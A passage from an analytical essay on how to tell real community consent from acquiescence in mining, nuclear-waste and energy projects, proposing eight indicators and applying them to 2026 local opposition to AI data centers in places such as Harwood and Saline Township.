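It is also not always clear whose refusal should count. The Canadian site is about 40 kilometers from Ignace and outside its boundaries. Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the site is on its territory, challenged the choice in court in December 2024. Östhammar canceled a planned referendum in 2018, so its residents were never asked directly. The Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, where Frey and Oberholzer-Gee had studied the effect of payments, agreed in 1994 to host a repository, but voters in the surrounding canton rejected it the following year. After the canton refused again in 2002, parliament abolished the cantons' veto.

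### Whether refusal is what makes consent

A community's yes is good evidence of support only if the community had a right to refuse. When Östhammar's council approved the repository, it knew that SKB had left Storuman and Malå after they said no, so its members had good reason to believe that they could refuse too. The PKKP's agreement with Rio Tinto is much harder to interpret, because the company could have carried on as planned whether or not the PKKP supported the mine.

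People can agree to something wholeheartedly even when they have no alternative. A resident of a mining town may have studied the plans and want the mine, even though the ministry would have ignored a refusal. But without a right to refuse, the company and the ministry cannot tell this resident from a neighbor who signed the same form because resistance seemed pointless. The right to refuse also improves the offer, since a company that needs residents' agreement has a reason to show them all four pit designs.

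The right has to be usable, and a law is neither necessary nor enough for that. Esquel's vote was probably not binding, but the town could refuse because its politicians gave in. The PKKP had a right on paper to seek federal protection, but a contract, a deadline and a load of explosives made it useless. People can use a right to refuse only if they hear about the project in time, know what the alternatives are, and can expect others to respect their answer. The right also has to last after people first agree. Wabigoon Lake's members agreed only to further study, and the nation has said this is not approval of the repository. It will carry out its own regulatory review before deciding.

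Even a usable right to refuse is not enough for legitimate consent. A town with a firm veto can vote yes after reading a misleading safety study, and its council can agree to something that most residents oppose. The agreement is then uninformed or comes from the wrong people.

### When a few people can block what many need

Used nuclear fuel remains dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Canada keeps it in temporary storage, mostly at its power plants. If every possible host refused a permanent site, the people who live near those plants would have to keep the waste, and most of them never agreed to that either.

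This is a good reason not to make every veto absolute, but a weaker reason to have no veto at all, because a refusal usually blocks one site and not the whole project. Sweden still found a place for its waste after Storuman and Malå refused. The Swedish override is a reasonable compromise, since the government has to look for a willing host and a better site before it can overrule a refusal. If it could do so whenever that was convenient, residents would have little reason to believe in the veto.

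The objection is weaker still when a company wants something only because it would be profitable. To spare the shelters at Juukan Gorge, Rio Tinto would have had to give up about 8 million tonnes of ore, which it valued at A$135 million, but it could still have expanded the mine. No large group of people needed that ore. A company that says the public needs its project should have to show that the public needs it in that place.

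### When refusing costs too much

A community may have a right to refuse but be too poor to use it. Ignace has about 1,200 people, and its population has fallen since the nearby mines closed. The C$170 million comes to roughly C$1,800 per resident per year, not counting the jobs.

But poor communities sometimes refuse. Most people in the region around Tambogrande were poor, and Manhattan Minerals had promised 300 mining jobs and new homes for everyone it displaced. The voters still refused, probably partly because the valley's fruit crops, worth more than US$100 million, gave them another source of income. A town with nothing comparable to protect might have accepted, and its consent would have been real but unfair. Forbidding such a town to accept would not help it, because it would still be poor and would have one fewer option.

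It makes more sense to reduce what a community loses by refusing. A developer can pay for the community's lawyers and scientists whatever it decides, and a government can make sure that clinics and schools do not depend on the project. In Sweden, before choosing a site, SKB and its owners agreed to support development worth up to 2 billion kronor in Östhammar and Oskarshamn, with three-quarters going to the municipality that did not get the repository. Oskarshamn had been willing to host it, so this was not a payment for refusing, but each municipality would benefit even if it was not chosen.

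In Western Australia, by contrast, the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia found that companies effectively offered the mining agreements on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and that traditional owners who refused lost access to royalties, training and jobs. Those who signed usually gave up the right to object. Sara Slattery, a traditional owner, told the inquiry that her people were spending their mining royalties on protecting their heritage from mining companies.

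## Indicators that separate consent from acquiescence

Rio Tinto's contract helped keep the traditional owners of Juukan Gorge quiet. Other companies face silence that no contract explains. Few residents come to meetings, nobody files a complaint, and managers have to decide what that means. Yates and Horvath (2013) include "absence of opposition" among the forms a social license for natural resource projects can take, at the low end of a range that rises to open advocacy. A manager who takes this view can treat a town's silence as consent.

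### Why silence is weak evidence

Around 1970 John Gaventa, a young activist who later became a political scientist, first visited the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British company with absentee owners had dominated the valley for decades. The land was rich in coal, but many residents were out of work and malnourished, and miners suffered from black lung disease. There had been violent union struggles, yet most people put up with their situation. Gaventa tried to explain why in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980).

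Gaventa's explanation draws on Steven Lukes, who supervised the research. Lukes's *Power: A Radical View*, first published in 1974, describes three views of power, each broader than the last. The narrowest covers only open disputes. If a coal company and its neighbors argue over a new mine and the county sides with the company, the company has power by this view. Robert Dahl studied New Haven this way, by counting whose proposals won and whose lost.

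Two critics of Dahl, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, pointed out that powerful people can also keep a dispute from starting. Residents may complain at home about the company's low taxes, while the county never puts the subject on its agenda. Lukes thought this still left out the most effective form of power, which prevents people from having grievances at all. They may accept their position because they can't imagine another one, it seems natural, or they have learned to value it.

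Gaventa (2020), in *Beyond the Prepositions*, recalls that local elites in the valley he studied shaped decisions about resources, kept threatening issues off the agenda, and over time gave people a sense that nothing they did would matter. Someone who has lost several disputes may be as quiet as someone who has never had a chance to complain, or who has never thought of complaining. A private interview might reveal the first two kinds of silence but would probably miss the third.

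Lukes's third form of power is hard to prove. Nelson Polsby, a defender of Dahl's approach, objected that if researchers can decide what people's "real" interests are, they can accuse anyone who disagrees with them of false consciousness. An activist who hates a mine could then dismiss every resident who likes it. Lukes later admitted that he had oversimplified people's interests, since everyone has several and they often conflict. A miner may want both clean water and a job, and nobody else can say which is the real interest.

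Comparing similar places avoids some of this guesswork. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. A difference in how much residents minded the smoke is unlikely to explain the 13-year gap.

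James Scott, who studied how people resist the powerful, thought Gaventa had also missed hidden resistance. Scott believed that no system of power ever wins complete consent, and that people resist in ways that elites and visiting researchers don't see. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, called this one of the most useful criticisms of the book. On returning to the subject, Gaventa described many local campaigns, some new and some overlooked the first time. Two large groups that fought destructive mining and unfair taxes had grown out of activists' research into who owned the land. This suggests that some of the earlier quiet came from a lack of information and allies, although it doesn't show what everyone else in the valley thought.

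Twenty protesters may speak for most of a town or only for themselves, so Vanclay's view that open protest rules out a social license is a little too strong. But Vanclay is right that a lack of protest doesn't prove a license exists. Glückler and Gutiérrez (2025), in *Social license to operate*, describe three situations in which people keep quiet without approving, which are when they are afraid, when they don't know what a project will do to them, and when they depend on one industry for their living. Venezuela's government, for example, had a record of using the police against dissent. When it signed an oil contract with Chevron without consulting the affected communities, those communities did not actively demand a say.

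Silence is weaker evidence of consent when objecting is risky, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a town has 200 adults, of whom 100 oppose a mine and 100 don't mind it. People could lose their jobs for complaining, so 90 of the opponents keep quiet, as do 95 of the others. Of these 185 quiet people, 49 percent are opponents, about the same share as in the whole town, so the company learns almost nothing from their silence. If objecting were safe and only 20 opponents kept quiet, along with the same 95 others, 17 percent of the 115 quiet people would be opponents. Silence would then be fairly good evidence that someone didn't mind the mine, but the company still couldn't tell from it who would object if they knew more.

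### What people mean when they say they accept

A company can survey people instead of guessing, but the results depend on what the survey asks. In *Public beliefs about high-voltage power lines*, Aas, Devine-Wright and colleagues (2014) surveyed 5,107 adults in the United Kingdom, Norway and Sweden, using samples chosen to represent each country's population. They asked people whether they accepted power lines and, separately, whether they supported them. They asked both questions about power lines in general and about a new high-voltage line near the respondent's home.

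The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The percentages in brackets are the shares of people who answered "don't know."

| | UK | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept power lines in general | 3.53 (6.7%) | 3.85 (3.5%) | 3.77 (10.6%) |
| Support power lines in general | 2.96 (12.2%) | 3.18 (6.9%) | 3.52 (15.4%) |
| *Gap between acceptance and support* | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
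| Would accept a new line near home | 2.56 (9.0%) | 2.98 (4.0%) | 2.88 (11.9%) |
| Would support a new line near home | 2.35 (8.7%) | 2.77 (6.9%) | 2.64 (14.2%) |
| *Gap between acceptance and support* | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

People in all three countries were readier to accept power lines than to support them. The British averages were above the midpoint for acceptance and below it for support, so a grid company could truthfully report that Britons on the whole accept power lines, and its opponents that they don't support them. The choice of word also affects how countries compare. Norway and Sweden scored about the same on general acceptance, but Sweden scored clearly higher on general support.

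Aas and colleagues conclude that acceptance and support mean different things, although people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. The survey shows that a company can raise its score by up to two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale by asking about acceptance instead of support.

Acceptance fell much further when the line was near home, by 0.97 points in the UK, 0.87 in Norway and 0.89 in Sweden. Part of this drop may come from the wording, since the general question covered overhead lines of any kind, including those people have lived with for years, while the local one was about building a new high-voltage line. Even so, the result fits the triangle model's distinction between general and community acceptance.

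When Aas and colleagues surveyed people in Norway, Sweden and the UK, more answered "don't know" about supporting power lines in general than about accepting them. The same was true of a nearby line in Norway and Sweden, but in the UK the two rates were almost equal. A company that publishes only an average leaves these people out. "Don't know" answers were most common when people were asked whether they trusted the national grid operator, with 45 percent of Swedes giving that answer, compared with about 20 percent in the other two countries. Respondents in all three countries also rated their familiarity with the power line system below the midpoint, so many of them were accepting or rejecting something they felt they knew little about.

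In the survey, people's willingness to accept a line near home had little to do with how involved they thought local residents were in the decisions, which is a problem for treating acceptance as a sign of consent. Respondents thought residents had little involvement in decisions about new lines, with averages between 2.01 and 2.46, compared with at least 4.50 for the grid operators. Sweden had the lowest average for residents, although its planning system involves the most consultation. The correlations between perceived resident involvement and acceptance were only 0.11 to 0.20, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. The correlations between trust in the grid operator and acceptance were 0.37 to 0.48.

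These are correlations, and respondents were judging how residents are treated in general, not a decision they had taken part in. But the correlations suggest that a grid company could raise acceptance by improving its reputation, without giving residents more say. A survey that measured only acceptance could not distinguish this from acceptance gained by giving residents more say.

### Whose agreement it is

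A signed agreement expresses the consent only of the people its signers represent, even if it seems more solid than a survey. In Nunavut, the largely Inuit territory in the Canadian Arctic, the land claims agreement requires a developer to negotiate an impact and benefit agreement with the local Inuit organization before any major project begins, Petroleum News reported. Such an agreement sets out what each side owes the other, including benefits such as jobs. In 2004 the Inuit association for Nunavut's Kitikmeot region, which includes the hamlet of Cambridge Bay, negotiated one with Tahera Diamond Corporation for its Jericho diamond mine.

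The association represented only the beneficiaries of the land claim. *Impact and Benefit Agreements and the Political Ecology of Mineral Development* (Hitch, 2006) found that the company and the association held most of the power to decide. Other residents had few opportunities to contribute, and the hamlet's government also had little influence. *Emergence of Differential Social License* (Hitch, Tost and colleagues, 2017) calls the result a "differential social license," meaning that acceptance was uneven and reflected who had been able to take part in the decision. It warns that this can cause conflict in a mixed community.

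The inequality may be fair. The Inuit negotiated the land claim because the land was theirs, and a teacher who moves north for a few years has less right to decide what happens to it. If everyone in the hamlet had an equal vote, newcomers could in principle outvote the people whose consent matters most. But the teacher may also have to live with the mine's effects on housing or the clinic, so somebody should at least hear the teacher's objection.

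A regional association can also sign an agreement that many of its members in one hamlet dislike. *Assessing the effectiveness of Impact and Benefit Agreements*, a thesis on the neighboring Northwest Territories, found that such agreements were generally meeting their objectives from the perspective of their Aboriginal signatories. This is good evidence that the agreements worked for those groups, but weaker evidence about residents who were not party to them. A company that announces "the community agreed" should therefore be able to name who signed, whom they represented, and which residents had no representative.

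### Eight indicators

Silence, poll results and signatures are easier to interpret when the conditions behind them are known. Outsiders can find out whether residents had a chance to refuse, who paid for the water study, and what happened to the last person who complained. These facts help them judge whether residents agreed freely, which they can't observe directly.

The table lists eight such indicators, synthesized from the research and cases from mining, energy, nuclear waste and biotechnology. No study provides this list, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

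| Indicator | Evidence to look for | How a company can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can refuse, and sometimes do | The company said beforehand what a refusal would stop, and it has dropped similar projects after a no | Let people reject details, such as the color of the pylons, or point to refusals of projects it hardly wanted |
| 2. The company asks before it commits itself | The consultation began before the company bought land, signed supply contracts or chose a design | Call the project a "proposal" long after spending heavily on it |
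| 3. Information comes from independent sources | Residents chose their own experts, and the company could not edit the findings | Hire an "independent" consultant who relies on the company for work |
| 4. The people affected choose their own representatives | They held an election or followed their own customs, and the representatives report back to them | Appoint friendly residents to a panel, or sign with a group that speaks for only some of the people affected |
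| 5. Objecting is safe and affordable | Critics have kept their jobs, leases and grants, and can get free legal help | Open a complaints line while its contracts forbid criticism |
| 6. What people say changes the project, and others can trace how | A public record links each objection to a change or to a reason for making none | Put an obvious flaw in the first plan, remove it, and credit the residents |
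| 7. People can withdraw their agreement when the facts change | The agreement sets review dates and lets residents pause the work | Hold reviews that can only make recommendations |
| 8. Support survives hearing the costs | The same people still agree after critics have made their best case | Mention each cost only to explain why it is small |

Most of the indicators each test one part of the definition of consent. Residents could have refused only if the company asked in time, objecting was safe, and a refusal would have stopped something. They were informed only if they had heard about the drawbacks and someone other than the company could check the facts. Whether residents chose their own representatives matters because the agreement has to come from the people affected.

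A traceable change to the project shows that the company was listening, which makes it more credible that a refusal would also have counted. Consent doesn't require such a change, since people can consent to a plan that needed none.

Outsiders should begin with documents, which are much harder to fake than the rest of this evidence. A company can choose which residents to photograph at a meeting, but it can't easily change the date on a land purchase or remove a clause from a contract that residents already hold. If the company ordered its turbines in March and held its first meeting in June, attendance at the meeting hardly matters.

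Whether people can object safely is hard to judge from documents alone. Glückler and Gutiérrez report that a US federal court found in 2024 that the banana company Chiquita had given substantial assistance to paramilitary groups in Colombia, which helped seize land from peasants and suppress union organizers. No complaints procedure could have made people feel safe there. In less violent places, an outsider can compare what people say in public with what they say anonymously. If 10 percent of residents object at a meeting and 50 percent object in a secret ballot, many probably think speaking up is risky. The comparison only works if the same sort of people take part in both, because those who go to meetings may simply like the project more.

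Companies can also respond to a request by providing something residents didn't ask for. A company may build a school, which is good publicity, when residents had asked about dust from the mine. Glückler and Gutiérrez interviewed a community relations manager who complained that some other companies deal only with education, even where it isn't what the area most needs. A record that lists each request beside the company's response makes this substitution easy to spot. Most of the troubled projects among the 47 case studies changed little, so outsiders have good reason to ask for the record.

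Information that is officially public can still be inaccessible. Glückler and Gutiérrez report that before the vote at Esquel, the provincial government had refused to let residents see the mine's environmental assessment because it was "too technical." The residents needed the document and someone to explain it, so a company that provides only the document has not done enough.

Critics can exaggerate costs as easily as companies can play them down, so a fair test of whether support survives once people hear about the costs needs material that both sides have checked. The closed groups in GM Nation? came fairly close to this. If support falls, people's first answer may simply have been uninformed, and neither side has necessarily manipulated them.

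A mining company and a town can agree in advance on what would reopen the town's decision to accept a mine, such as arsenic in the wells above a certain level or a plan to double the size of the pit. The company may reasonably object to an unlimited right to withdraw, because it can't spend a billion dollars on a mine if the town might change its mind after the next election, and lenders would refuse to finance it. If the conditions are set in advance, the company knows which risks it is taking, and residents don't have to foresee everything before they sign.

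Each indicator can also give a false alarm. A developer whose projects nobody has ever refused may be ignoring refusals, or it may propose only projects that people want. Outsiders can check how it chooses its sites and whether anyone who wanted to refuse had a way to do so. The Jericho agreement shows why the indicators are worth checking separately. It does well on timing, because the law required an agreement before the project began, but it represents the beneficiaries of the land claim better than their neighbors.

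### The dispute over scoring

Managers tend to want a single number for social license, and Robert Boutilier and Ian Thomson, the consultants behind the pyramid model, set out to provide one. In *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, they describe starting with a mine whose levels of acceptance they had studied over 15 years. They wrote about two dozen statements and asked representatives of the mine's stakeholder groups to rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale.

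*A Measure of the Social License to Operate* (Boutilier, 2017) describes how the scale was later shortened. After surveys about mines and infrastructure in several countries, Boutilier reduced the list to 12 statements using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together. People who agreed with one of the 12 usually agreed with the others (high internal consistency). Boutilier also compared the scores with qualitative judgments of how much social license each project had.

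Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) argue that managers can't use the idea of a social license unless they can measure it. They say this amounts to measuring the social and political risks and opportunities that stakeholders present. With a score, a company can see that relations are getting worse before anyone blocks a road. A survey may also reach people who would never speak at a meeting, especially if it is anonymous.

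Vanclay takes the opposite view, that a social license is only a metaphor and "certainly not something that should be measured." He argues that it changes all the time, so an assessment made on one date can't capture it, and that communities grant it, so companies shouldn't announce that they have it. The first objection is not decisive, because a company can repeat a survey every few months. The second is stronger, because a company that pays for the survey, chooses whom to ask and publishes the score is close to awarding the license to itself.

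The scale's main weakness, however, is that it defines a social license by people's perceptions of trust and justice in their relationship with the company. Internal consistency shows that the 12 statements are related, but not that they measure consent. Like the pyramid, the scale does not test whether people could have refused. Asking the representatives of groups also raises the same problem as in Cambridge Bay, since people without a representative are left out of the score.

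Averages can hide opposition too. Suppose that 100 people in each of two villages rate a project from 1 to 5. In one village, 80 people answer 4 and 20 answer 3. In the other, 70 answer 5 and 30 answer 1. Both villages average 3.8, but only the second has people who strongly oppose the project. If those 30 people live beside the pit, the company needs to know about their answers more than anyone else's.

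Surveys are therefore useful for finding out what people think of a company, if it publishes the full range of answers, including the "don't knows," and someone independent chooses the sample. The eight indicators are less suited to a total score, because a company could then make up for a missing right to refuse with good brochures and a well-run committee. A project could meet seven of the eight and still lack consent if the people living beside it could not refuse it.

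## Local consent to AI data centers

A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest new ones train AI models and run them for users. Data centers are the part of the AI industry most like a mine, because each one stays in one place, has neighbors who are easy to identify, and needs permits that officials can deny. Nadella's warning that the public might withdraw its permission to turn energy into tokens was about the work done in these buildings.

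The comparison with a mine fails in one respect, because a gold mine has to be where the gold is, while a data center can go almost anywhere that has land, fiber-optic cable and a lot of electricity. A town that refuses one rarely deprives the whole country of it, so there is less reason to override the refusal than there would be with nuclear waste. But a developer can also build just across the town's boundary. When Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighboring city of Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Superior has no say over what Hermantown allows on its own land.

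### How much opposition there is

Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, produces most of the figures that news reports quote. It adds up the planned investment in American projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its early report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years. Quarterly figures followed in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Another tracker, Relae, counts only cancellations (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

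| Period | Source of the count | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to early 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked | | $18 billion |
| Two years to early 2025 | Data Center Watch | Delayed | | $46 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
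| July to September 2026 | Relae | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

The two $64 billion figures measure different things. The early report's figure covers two years, and nearly three-quarters of it is for delayed projects, which developers may still build. Relae's figure covers a single quarter and includes only canceled projects. Local governments formally denied seven of those 16 projects and ended four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae counted seven cancellations in the same quarter of the previous year.

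The 45 projects in the second quarter were more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. The share of all data centers that residents fight may be lower, because an organization that looks for disputes will tend to find disputed projects. Developers also keep proposing new data centers. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 proposals worldwide for sites of more than 100 megawatts in the first half of 2026, and described the number as still at historic levels.

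Organized opposition has grown. Data Center Watch knew of 396 active groups at the end of 2025, 833 three months later and 843 by the summer, in every state except Hawaii. It is less clear how many of their supporters live near a site. A petition against one project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures, and most of the signers probably do not live near the site.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area (48 percent strongly), while about a quarter were in favor. By comparison, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports only 49 percent opposed in a survey that ended the same month. The gap is probably mostly because Annenberg let people say that they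 neither supported nor opposed a data center, while Gallup asked them to pick a side.

By July, opposition in Annenberg's survey had reached 61 percent. Support had fallen from 21 to 14 percent, and a quarter of respondents took neither side. In TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), only 4 percent strongly supported a data center nearby. These polls all measured support or opposition, not whether people would put up with a data center. If the European surveys on power lines are a guide, a question about acceptance would get somewhat more favorable answers.

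### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on local data center measures. The election website Ballotpedia counted 41 measures and found that voters sided against data centers in 40 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Other counts differ slightly because they define a data center measure differently. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, includes zoning referendums on particular sites, agreements with developers and advisory questions.

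Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. Five were full bans, 12 were partial bans, three were six-month moratoriums in Maine, and two in Illinois only stated an opinion. The rest set zoning rules or required a public vote on projects above a certain size. Ohio had 21 measures on the ballot. Five of its towns banned all data centers, and four banned those that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

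Elsewhere, voters rejected ballot questions that favored data centers. In Joliet, Illinois, for example, nearly 80 percent of voters said the city council should not approve AI data centers (Miller 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). The vote was advisory, so the council can ignore it.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) puts the total vote against data centers at 77 percent. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they came mostly from places where people were already angry, as did the local votes on mining in Latin America. The national polls make it unlikely that location alone explains the results, but they don't show that every town would vote the same way.

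The vote's effect on national politics is harder to judge. Whalen (2026), in *Voters across the country reject data centers*, reported that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, and the answers don't show whether voters supported or opposed them.

### Harwood, North Dakota

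Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, was the only exception in November. News reports described it as the town that voted for data centers, but the order of events suggests a different reading.

In July 2025 the mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed confidentiality agreements with Applied Digital, a Texas developer. Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, says residents learned of the data center about three weeks before construction began that September. His wife, Amanda, said the news felt *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, which became the title of Rogelberg (2026). The city council rezoned 320 acres from farmland to light industry in September. The first phase covers 160 acres and will house computers for Oracle, and the site could grow to 900 acres.

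Nick Phillips, an Applied Digital executive, gave Rogelberg a different account. He said the company goes well beyond what the law requires by holding town halls, public forums and one-on-one meetings. Both accounts could be true. A company can hold many conversations in three weeks, but by then the mayor had known about the project for at least a month and had promised not to discuss it.

Swartz worried about noise because an elementary school is within about a mile of the site. He says he was not allowed to speak at a council meeting. He and other residents formed a group called Voices of Harwood, and by January 2026 they had drafted an amendment to the town's charter. For large projects, it would have required an independent review of the technical information, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence, but it would not have banned anything. Mayor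 Blake Hankey opposed it, arguing that it would also affect other businesses and cost too much for such a small city.

The town rejected the amendment by 325 votes to 105. Construction of the data center had begun more than a year earlier, and the amendment would not have applied to it. Voters could have opposed the amendment because they supported the data center, worried about the cost of reviews, or thought the matter was settled. The result is good evidence that most voters did not want this particular procedure, but weak evidence that they had consented to the data center, since they were never asked to vote on it.

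### Saline Township, Michigan

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,300 people near Ann Arbor, voted 4–1 against rezoning several hundred acres of farmland for a data center. The developer, Related Digital, had arranged to buy the land. The data center would serve OpenAI and Oracle and draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, more than many nuclear reactors produce.

Within days the developer and the landowners sued. They argued that Saline Township had violated a Michigan law that bars townships from completely excluding a land use for which there is a demonstrated need. A few weeks later the board agreed to a settlement that let the data center go ahead and required the developer to pay about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects.

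Lawyers call this kind of settlement a consent judgment because both sides agree to the court order. But the township had already refused consent in the ordinary sense, and it changed its position when the alternative was an expensive lawsuit that it might lose. The $14 million is a substantial sum for a small township, but the township accepted it after its refusal had failed, so the acceptance is weak evidence of what residents wanted.

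The lawsuit had some merit. A landowner has a legitimate interest in selling, and American zoning law rightly limits what neighbors can forbid, since towns have used zoning to keep out apartment buildings and poorer families. But a right to refuse is weak if the town can't afford to defend it in court. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) reported that developers elsewhere were also fighting back and had begun to win.

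### What the companies promise

In January 2026, Microsoft announced a program called Community-First AI Infrastructure. OpenAI followed within days with commitments for Stargate, its data center program, and Anthropic made its own promises about electricity in February. On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House.

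| Commitment | Main promises | What could make it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Pay electricity rates that cover its costs, replenish more water than it uses, seek no cuts in local property tax, train local workers | Rates that a regulator approves, or an agreement with the town |
| OpenAI | Write a plan for each Stargate site and pay its own way on energy | Contracts for each site |
| Anthropic | Pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need, bring new power and cover price increases it causes | Contracts with utilities |
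| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Build, bring or buy new power, and pay for it and for grid upgrades even if the power goes unused | Contracts and rates that state regulators approve |

All four are voluntary, and none set up an outside body to check compliance or gave residents a way to enforce the promises. State utility regulators can check part of what the companies say about electricity, because they approve rates and often review large contracts. For water, hiring and training, residents mostly have to rely on what the company reports, unless the town has written the promise into a permit or development agreement.

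A promise not to raise people's bills is particularly hard to check. Bills also rise because of storms, gas prices and old power lines, so checking the promise requires an estimate of what a household would have paid without the data center. A rule about specific payments is easier to enforce. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered new data centers in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. If the AI boom ends early, the data center's owner still has to pay for most of the capacity the utility prepared for it. The order covers companies whether or not they made a pledge, and it protects households better than any of the pledges.

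Residents also need to know which company made the promise. Anthropic's commitments apply to the data centers it builds. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, it said only that it was exploring what else to do. In Harwood's case, Oracle signed the White House pledge, but Applied Digital, which is building the data center and deals with the town, was not among the original signatories.

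The companies have offered to leave neighbors no worse off, and in some cases better off, as economists recommend, but they have not offered to stay away from towns that refuse. Although Microsoft dropped a planned data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, residents of other towns cannot tell from its January commitments whether it would do so again.

### What a data center costs and brings in

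The best evidence for the industry comes from Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The state legislature's research commission (JLARC), which had no stake in promoting data centers, studied them in a December 2024 report.

It found that data centers were then paying the full cost of serving them, so other customers were not subsidizing them. Most used about as much water as a large office building or less, although a few used far more. In five Virginia localities with established data centers, the centers brought in from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. A county with a large cluster can use that money to fund schools or keep homeowners' taxes down, and data centers add almost no students to those schools.

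Jobs are a weaker argument. JLARC found that a typical data center can employ about 1,500 workers at peak construction but only about 50 once it is running, roughly half of them contractors. This matters for consent because jobs are the main reason supporters give. In Gallup's follow-up survey, 55 percent of those who favored a local data center mentioned employment. Some of them may be as badly informed as opponents who think every data center depletes local wells.

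The evidence is most mixed on electricity. Large new customers can lower everyone's rates by sharing the fixed cost of the grid, and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. That effect depends on spare capacity, and costs can rise for everyone when a region has to build new power plants and lines. JLARC estimated that this could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Virginia household's bill by 2040, before inflation. In the mid-Atlantic power market, the independent market monitor attributed to data centers $9.3 billion of the cost of one 2024 auction for future generating capacity. Households across 13 states and Washington, DC, share costs like these, whether or not their own town has approved a data center.

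President Trump has accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty, TechRadar reported, and says the buildings bring in "tremendous amounts of money." A county that turns down a third of its possible revenue makes a serious sacrifice, but residents may reasonably prefer quiet fields to a better-funded school, and we can't determine from the tax figures which they should choose.

### Whether residents could have refused

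Four of the eight indicators are especially informative here: whether people can refuse, whether the company asks before committing itself, whether objecting is safe and affordable, and whether people can withdraw their agreement.

American towns can refuse AI data centers, and some do. Relae counted 11 projects that local governments stopped in one quarter, a much better record than residents of most mining districts have. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reported that a permanent ban was heading for an easy win in June 2026 in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles. Consent to a data center from Monterey Park would therefore mean more than consent from Saline Township, where the refusal did not hold.

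The industry does worst on timing. Developers understandably want confidentiality agreements while they buy land, because landowners raise their prices and competitors move in when they hear that a technology company is buying. That reason no longer applies in the months after the purchase, when an official who has signed an agreement may know how much water a project needs but be unable to tell constituents. A developer could protect its negotiating position by buying an option on the land, which it can let lapse, and then announce the project before seeking rezoning. Some states have begun to restrict these agreements.

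Local governments can also use moratoriums to set their terms before considering data center projects. Independence County, Arkansas, passed one lasting through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a data center there. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months while it writes its rules. A moratorium before any proposal gives residents time to decide what they would accept without a developer waiting for an answer, but it can also keep out a project they would have liked.

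Objecting to a data center seems fairly safe in the United States. People have formed more than 800 opposition groups, and most who fight a project do not risk their job or their lease, as a critic in a mining town might. Silence is therefore somewhat better evidence of acceptance than it was in the Clear Fork Valley. The bigger obstacle is the cost of expert help. Residents need to understand noise models and utility contracts, and the people who can explain them usually work for the developer. Harwood's amendment would have required an independent review. Hankey fairly objected that a small city can't afford one, but the city could have asked the developer, which had billions of dollars to spend, to pay for it.

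Withdrawal is the least developed of the four, but a town can easily foresee some of the changes that might reopen its decision. A site may grow, as Harwood's could from 160 acres to 900, or its owner may add gas turbines when the grid can't supply enough power. A town can require a new vote before each of these changes and write limits on noise and water into the first permit. Residents of Janesville, Wisconsin, proposed a similar requirement after a developer offered to build an $8 billion campus on the site of a former General Motors plant. Their initiative would require voter approval for any project there above $450 million, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

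### The building, the company or AI

Annenberg's two surveys give the clearest evidence that most people who oppose a local data center object to the facility itself rather than to AI. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent, a difference too small to be significant.

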